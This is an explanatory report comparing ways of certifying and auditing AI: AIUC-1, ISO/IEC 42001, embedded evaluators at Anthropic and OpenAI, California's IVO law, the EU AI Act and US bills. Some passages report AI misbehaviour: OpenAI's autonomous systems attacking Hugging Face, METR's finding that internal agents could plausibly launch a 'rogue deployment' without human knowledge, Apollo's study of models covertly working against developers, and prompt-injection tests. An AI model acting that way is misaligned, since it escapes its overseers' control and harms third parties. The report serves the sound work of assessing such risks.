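AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps and using tools. A customer-service agent, for example, might look up an order and issue a refund without asking anyone. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched a certificate for them called AIUC-1. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by a cybersecurity executive, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society, which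 covers wider dangers such as cyberattacks.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. The applicant chooses which agents to submit, often starting with the riskiest. AIUC staff compare the applicant's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and help it fill any gaps. They then test the agent to see whether it makes up answers, leaks data, misuses its tools or obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in text it reads. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Most applicants finish in four to eight weeks.

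AIUC-1 relies more on testing the product than UL 3115 appears to. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors and holds the certificate, refers to thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if technical tests are repeated at least every three months. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer needs to know which version the agent met.

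Quarterly tests are this scheme's closest equivalent to UL's factory inspections. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to certify and which tools and data to include. A company could certify an agent that answers questions about deliveries while its customers mostly use another that handles refunds. Some controls may require only paperwork. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, for example, lists a requirement that companies "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse.

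In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the two describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1, including the quarterly retests, with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check how a company protects its customers' data. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such reports, calls the offering promising in *Schellman CEO*, but warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement.

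### Certifying a company's management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. As the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains, auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then return to assess how it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

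Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about tax. The auditors might ask who assessed the danger of wrong answers, who approves new versions and what staff do about complaints. The company could answer well and still decide that one wrong reply in twenty is acceptable, because the standard lets each organisation set such targets. The auditors can certify the company's management system without testing the chatbot's answers, so certification doesn't show that the chatbot is accurate.

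Good management still matters, particularly for products that change often, because a test result describes only one version of the chatbot and a working management system makes it more likely that somebody will test the next. But a buyer can't learn from the certificate how often the chatbot gets tax questions wrong.

Auditors therefore present ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 as complementary, and many sell both. BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' policies and operational controls for AIUC-1 and certifies management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Three national accreditation bodies have recognised its competence to issue the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, so that scheme lacks this outside check.

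| | What it covers | Evidence | Who tests or audits | Validity | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3115 | An AI product, or one component of it | Documents, process audits, demonstrations and stress tests | UL Solutions; the maker may run some tests | UL's description gives no fixed term | The mark; UL's case study on Qcells gives no test scores |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent or product | Policies, technical records and simulated attacks | AIUC tests; an auditor it has accredited reviews the evidence | 12 months, with tests at least every three | A badge; buyers have to ask for the full report |
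| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Documents, then checks of how the system works in practice | An accredited certification body | Three years, with annual audits | The certificate |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over data | Accountants' checks of those controls | Independent accountants | No expiry date; each report covers a stated date or period | Usually nothing in detail; companies share the report privately |

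### Will buyers ask for the mark?

AIUC-1's promoters present it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", and Papakonstantinou and colleagues also use SOC 2 as a model. No law made SOC 2 compulsory. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that large companies began to require outside evidence of security from their suppliers, who then needed reports to win contracts. They cite no source for this history, but the mechanism is easy to understand. A software supplier with 200 business customers might otherwise answer 200 security questionnaires. One report can replace much of that work, and the customers' security teams know how to read it.

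Established schemes also need updating. Umesh (2026) reported in October that the AICPA, the accountants' body, had proposed changes to the criteria behind SOC 2 (*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The consultation runs until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

A new certificate is hard to establish because buyers cannot easily require what few sellers have. If ten suppliers bid for a contract and only one is certified, a buyer that requires the certificate has a single bidder and little bargaining power. If eight are certified, the buyer loses little by requiring it, and the other two have good reason to apply.

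AIUC-1 still seems to be near the beginning of this process. In May 2026, Fieldguide said it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn the certificate. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in November that BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it. KPMG's US firm said it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. These announcements show that sellers think the certificate is worth advertising. They also suggest that each company's direct rivals did not yet have it, which would be unlikely if buyers already insisted on it.

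There is little direct evidence of demand. Sigman writes that business buyers increasingly ask about AI governance when they choose suppliers, but Sigman's firm earns money from the audits. Zeltser considers requests from buyers the clearest reason for a seller to apply, but says early adoption could help build trust even without such requests. The AICPA's involvement may bring more requests, since it associates AIUC-1 with a report that many buyers already know.

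Households seem less likely to follow the same path. In a 2025 Pew survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That leaves room for a trusted mark, but it doesn't show that people would pay more for a certified chatbot or give up an uncertified one they like. A good grade from Stiftung Warentest can sell olive oil, but shoppers see the grade on the bottle while choosing between brands. People often encounter an AI agent only when they need help from a bank or phone company they have already chosen.

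Customers could look the agent up in a public registry. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation for computer security, began to let companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its registry, which also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. But Fin's guide advises business buyers to ask for the full report instead of relying on the mark, because only the report explains what AIUC tested and how the agent performed. Customers with a question about a phone bill will not ask for the full report, and they might not be given it if they asked.

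Business buyers could demand certificates on their customers' behalf. A bank that requires AIUC-1 from its chatbot supplier may protect customers from made-up account rules and leaks of personal data. However, the scheme mainly covers risks that the bank wants to avoid. Consumer Reports' standard requires telling a refused borrower that she can challenge the decision. The controls in Fin's guide do not include this, and the bank may save money if she doesn't challenge it.

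Buyers can also weaken a certificate by checking only that it exists. Zeltser notes that auditors who promised "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports have threatened the credibility of the whole scheme. A seller that needs a report only to satisfy a purchasing department has little reason to choose a stricter auditor.

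## The case for auditing the company from inside

UL and AIUC certify products that companies have decided to sell. But AI developers also use unreleased models to write code and do research. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Outside testers usually get a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development.

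Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and more than 40 co-authors had made the general case in a January 2026 paper. They argue that some of the most serious risks come from models the public never uses, weak security and company decisions. Testing a purchased product cannot uncover these risks, so auditors need to work inside the company. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI, including Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, UL Solutions and AIUC, and these organisations would gain work if such audits became common.

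### Why examine the company?

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- Misuse: somebody deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack.
- Unintended behaviour: the system makes mistakes or pursues the wrong goal, and harms its user or other people.
- Information security: somebody steals a model or users' data, or tampers with them.
- Social effects: people become addicted to AI, for example, or a chatbot makes self-harm easier.

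A tester posing as a customer can at least partly investigate the first two by typing requests. But the tester can't learn from a chat window how well the company guards the files that contain the model. A thief who copied those files could run the model without the product's filters. Signs of addiction appear in the habits of many users over months, and the company holds those records.

Auditors would judge how the company handles each kind of risk against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry.

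Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because risk depends on how its software, hardware and management work together. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, an auditor could correctly report that a model refused every dangerous request in a test, but the company would still be dangerous if 200 employees used a version that never refuses and an outsider could gain access to it with a single stolen password.

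These auditors would also test the technology, and would choose their own measures where the company's are too weak. Auditors under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, can certify a company without testing its models.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has only read a company's own summary can reach the same verdict as one who has spent months examining its records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

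**AAL-1** was the highest level anyone in the industry had reached when the paper came out. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and trusts that it is accurate and complete. The conclusion mostly concerns one system, for instance that a particular model did not help with a certain kind of attack. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

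AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. The auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and can reach a conclusion about risks across the company. The evidence might include training records, the minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. The auditor still has to trust that nobody has hidden anything important.

An **AAL-3** audit would rely on fewer assumptions and cover all the relevant systems, processes and risks. For example, instead of accepting the company's list of the models it has trained, an auditor might compare the list with records of how much computing power the company used.

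AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion, including false records or a secret model trained in another data centre. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons, and the paper calls for research and early trials.

Higher levels also take longer, since checking records is slower than accepting a summary. The first assessments inside AI companies, arranged in 2026, last between six weeks and four months.

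An AAL describes confidence in the audit, though it is easy to mistake for a safety grade. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor, with stronger evidence than an AAL-1 audit would have.

### Testing a claim from both sides

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot's safeguards stop it from helping people break into others' computers. A tester opens an ordinary account and makes 300 varied requests, some disguised as schoolwork. If the chatbot helps with six, the tester can publish the conversations to show that the claim is false as stated.

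If the chatbot refuses all 300 requests, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it would help with fewer than one in 100 requests of the same kind. But attackers can keep trying new wordings. If one in 100 works, an attacker who tries 100 has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that does, and can then share it.

An AAL-2 auditor would start with the company's records. The auditor could ask which products the safeguards cover, read the company's own test results, including the bad ones, and check how staff handled a sample of alerts. This might reveal that the safeguards run in the public app but not in the version sold to businesses, or that alerts go unread for nine days. The tester's 300 refusals would not reveal either problem. The audit could also help the company, for example by showing that staff had already found the weakness behind the six failures and were testing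 a fix.

The tester could truthfully write, "On 4 March the public chatbot refused all 300 of our requests." The auditor could write, "From March to May the safeguards covered these products, and staff handled alerts as the company's policy requires." The auditor's statement is much broader, but it is reliable only if the company's logs are complete. It could also go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold.

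### Evaluators move in

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried a company-level assessment in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the two agreed which confidential facts could be made public. The companies had no right to approve the public version, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

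METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment highly robust against security and monitoring. Customers could not have investigated this, because it concerned models and security measures inside the companies.

METR disclosed the exercise's weaknesses. Any company could have dropped out without the public learning of it. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't learn from the report which of the four was the most careful. A consumer magazine's ratings would show that first.

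In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the first team to get it came from METR. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

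OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements covering four organisations. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can give a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but customers don't know about the weakness in the meantime.

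| Company and assessor | What the assessor examines | Access and time | Particular limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
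| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Versions of the model saved during training, and monitoring records | OpenAI's general terms |
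| OpenAI and Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot at OpenAI that covers training, testing and internal use. Apollo can report what staff tell its assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors find other evidence. If an engineer said that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, for example, a gap in the logs could serve as that evidence. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives the company some control over what its employees can reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

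Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

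Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agrees that its access falls short of an employee's. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its staff can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results, even though access to such models is a large part of the reason for working inside a company. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

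In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will investigate, but argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also says that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. The other three assessors have more to offer the public, because their agreements call for an independent assessment.

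### An audit for smaller systems

A housing agency with one AI tool could not host six specialists for four months. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a procedure that could suit it better, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They take the word "assurance" from accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. They also intend assurance to be more constructive than an audit, with assessors returning throughout development to recommend improvements. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also examine processes, so the difference is partly in the name.

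The assessor uses four documents:

- A chart of responsibilities lists who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether the tool is worthwhile to monitoring it in use.
- An interview guide has questions for each group, including managers, developers, users and the people the tool affects.
- A "maturity matrix" describes good practice at each stage, so that the assessor can grade both the work and its results.
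- A report template sets out the findings and recommends improvements.

The team tried the procedure on two systems, one that tags documents for a large private company and one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. A technical test of the housing tool might measure how accurately it predicts need. The interview guide also covers the officials who use the tool's output and the people who need housing. Both groups may know of problems that the data does not show.

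The researchers then interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that the procedure works in different organisations and identifies problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The people who designed the procedure also carried out both trials, and the six experts could only say how useful it seemed to them. Nobody has shown that systems with high grades for process treat people better. Kim and colleagues accept that proving this would take long studies in several fields. Each system also does one fairly narrow job, so the trials provide little evidence about auditing a general-purpose chatbot.

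### What can the public learn from a redacted report?

One objection to inside audits is that they serve boards and regulators, while the public gets a summary with the important parts missing. This is largely right for somebody choosing between two chatbots. A customer will not learn from METR's work at Anthropic whether Claude, the company's chatbot, gives better tax advice than ChatGPT.

An inside audit can protect people who are not customers, much as a factory inspection protects the neighbours. A person who has never used a chatbot could still suffer if criminals stole a powerful model and used it to attack a hospital. The public does not need to see the full audit report, but it does need reasons to believe the auditor.

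METR's first report on Anthropic under these closer arrangements shows how much access auditors might get. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development, which could leave people less time to find and fix dangerous faults.

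METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. So the public got the conclusion, the range of uncertainty and a description of what was missing. Readers can't check the estimate, but they know how much of it they are taking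 on METR's word.

An evaluator who has seen the private evidence can also tell the public whether a company's own account is fair. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The confidential version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read both versions and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

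METR has also criticised Anthropic on larger matters. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can learn from such disagreements where a company's public account was too reassuring, without seeing the confidential evidence.

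All of this depends on trusting METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply repeat Anthropic's views, but they don't answer the objection that Anthropic can withdraw its authority.

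A committee of the British House of Commons asked to see the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026 to provide the unredacted report, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from MPs who would read it in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

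## The case for certifiers designated by law

Anthropic invited METR in and could also dismiss it. Supporters of designation by law think that a private assessor should have public authority only if a public body sets its duties and can remove it. The government decides who is competent to test AI, publishes the conditions and drops assessors that break them, but it doesn't have to do the testing itself. National authorities in the European Union already oversee the notified bodies for medical devices in this way.

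### Regulatory markets

The best-known plan of this kind for AI comes from the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued that governments have the authority to regulate AI but too few specialists, and that the companies employing the specialists are not accountable to anyone outside. They proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and the regulators would work out how to achieve them.

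Suppose a government decides that delivery robots may injure at most one pedestrian per million kilometres travelled. Robot companies choose between two licensed regulators, partly on price. One inspects each software update before release, and the other fits every robot with a recorder and studies near misses. The government counts injuries, and if the robots overseen by the second regulator injure three pedestrians per million kilometres, that regulator loses its licence.

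Without that count, competition would reward whichever regulator demanded the least of its clients. Street injuries are common enough to count, but a government can't wait for AI-assisted attacks to happen before judging the regulators, because each attack might kill thousands of people. And nobody records most of the bad advice that chatbots give. In such cases officials would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise that governments lack.

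Fathom, an American non-profit, campaigns for a version of the plan that uses "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece by a member of Fathom in the Washington Examiner, dates the model to about a decade ago. Hadfield and Clark wanted to make companies hire a regulator, whereas Fathom wanted to attract them with legal protection. A company would face less legal risk if it showed an IVO that it took more than the usual care in an area such as children's safety, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* explained in October 2025.

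### California's first attempt

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, introduced SB 813 in February 2025 with Fathom's backing. Under the version senators debated that April, private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would apply to the state's attorney general for designation and then certify AI models and applications.

The certificate would have come with near-immunity from claims for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), explains that people harmed by a certified system could have won such claims only by proving intentional misconduct. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in the certified software of its self-driving cars but puts the cars on the streets anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable.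 The analysis adds that companies would have had a reason not to look for dangers, because ignorance would protect them from a finding of intent.

Trial lawyers, consumer advocates and business groups all opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good safety standard. They argued that injured people should not lose their claims because a company followed a poor one. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute objected to immunity and to handing a government job to private bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce thought that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and that the attorney general's office lacked the necessary technical expertise. TechNet, a trade association, preferred established standards bodies such as ISO and worried that the new certifiers would leave out the industry's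 views.

The bill also gave the attorney general little control over the certifiers. The office had to designate at least one and could not change an applicant's plan. Each applicant would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. The committee's analysis warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lowered their standards to win clients and risked only the loss of their designation.

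McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none. It stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

### The law that California passed

The Senate passed a new version in January 2026. As it stood that summer, the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for complying with the law and a more demanding one for safety. IVOs would have applied the safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the objections. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport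 and every other field that uses AI. TechNet feared that each state would define good practice differently.

Legislators dropped the commission and both sets of standards before the final votes in August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained on 9 September 2026.

The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, puts California's Government Operations Agency in charge. It defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". By 1 January 2028 the agency must develop and publish the requirements for applying and the criteria for choosing. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the tests, measurements and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

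- can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- finds and manages conflicts of interest, though it may charge the companies it assesses as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result;
- is free from those companies' control.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

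The 2028 deadline applies to this preparation. The law sets no date for the first designation, so Californians may have to wait until 2028 or later for an IVO.

The law does not require any company to hire a certifier. It also creates no certificate or mark for AI products, and the agency must state prominently on its website that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system or model.

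Only one sentence remains of the legal protection that Fathom originally sought. Under it, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and its maker shows the court that the chatbot passed an audit in March. The injured person could reply that the audit covered only privacy, or that the company replaced the model in May. The court would weigh all of this, much as the Consumer Attorneys said courts already could. But it may be hard to tell which audits count, because legislators dropped the plan for a commission to write the standards.

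| | Bill debated in April 2025 | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates the private bodies? | The attorney general | The Government Operations Agency |
| What do they issue? | Certificates for AI models and applications | Assessments; the law creates no certificate |
| Must companies use them? | No | No |
| What is the effect in court? | Near-immunity, which amendments reduced to a presumption of due care | Relevant evidence |
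| Is serious harm from an approved system a listed ground for removal? | Yes | No |
| Are outdated methods a listed ground for removal? | Yes | No |

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Unlike registration, designation as an IVO is meant to show that the agency has examined the auditor's expertise in AI risk.

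The best defence of a voluntary scheme without certificates, reached after 18 months of argument, is that California has repeatedly failed to require AI audits. Legislators removed audit requirements from bills on advanced models, health care and companion chatbots. Business groups opposing AB 1405 wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and what standards they must apply. On that view, California needs recognised auditors before it can sensibly require anyone to hire them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

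Other states are considering similar ideas. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of IVOs, including whether the state could license them, with a report due by 1 November 2026. *A. 11636*, a bill in the New York State Legislature, would let a state office accredit verifiers and revoke their accreditation. The office could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with leading AI developers for a time after they leave the verifier.

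### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Before putting such a system on the market, the maker must show that it meets requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among others. The law often lets the maker do this assessment alone, as with kettles.

The high-risk systems include AI for listed uses, such as scoring borrowers or sorting job applications, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. The requirements were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to the products a year later. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late, and a 2026 amendment set the dates below.

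| AI system | Who assesses it? | When do the requirements apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking and most other listed uses | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The maker, if it fully follows official European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | The notified body that checks the product | 2 August 2028 |
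| An ordinary general-purpose chatbot | Nobody; this procedure does not cover it | Not applicable |

A bank's system for refusing car loans would therefore be high-risk, but its maker could declare that it complied without asking any outsider. Even for face recognition, the notified body is mainly a fallback for makers that don't or can't follow the standards in full. (When police or immigration authorities will use the system and the law requires an outside check, a public authority takes the notified body's place.)

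A notified body has more formal power than a Californian IVO. If it finds that a system does not meet the requirements, it can refuse the certificate that the maker needs to sell the system. Certificates last up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for products, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The national authority that appointed the body must monitor it, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its appointment.

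The EU has thus given certifiers clear duties and a public overseer, but no role in assessing most of the AI that people encounter. People choosing between chatbots, for example, will not find a notified body's number on them.

### Promises and bills in Washington

The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor to check them too, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal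 requirements, so companies would hire auditors whom no public body has approved or can dismiss.

Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had published a much stricter proposal in June, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed IVO every six months. A federal centre for AI standards would issue the licences, and the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre's work from 2027 to 2029.

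The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give the centre much more information and authority than California's agency has. IVOs would send it every audit report, and it could order another audit to check the findings. The centre would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, or if advances in technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete.

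The draft would also protect the IVOs from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct had led to death or serious physical injury. California's first bill would have shielded the developer instead. Few organisations might accept the work if one disaster could bankrupt them, but with this immunity, the threat of losing their licence would be the main thing keeping them careful.

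In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two levels of outside checking. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires this auditor to be competent and financially independent, but its section on these audits does not require a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks were good enough.

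An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that the model's expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore leave a private organisation to make much of the judgement about how much danger a useful model justifies, which can't be settled by testing whether safeguards work.

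The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours the bill because it would license expert assessors instead of fixing detailed technical rules in law. The main dispute is over how far federal law should override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall, because it would override too many state laws. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower, but still covers state audit requirements for catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, including those in SB 315, an Illinois measure that requires large developers to have a yearly outside audit. SB 813 would probably survive, since it imposes no duties on developers. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

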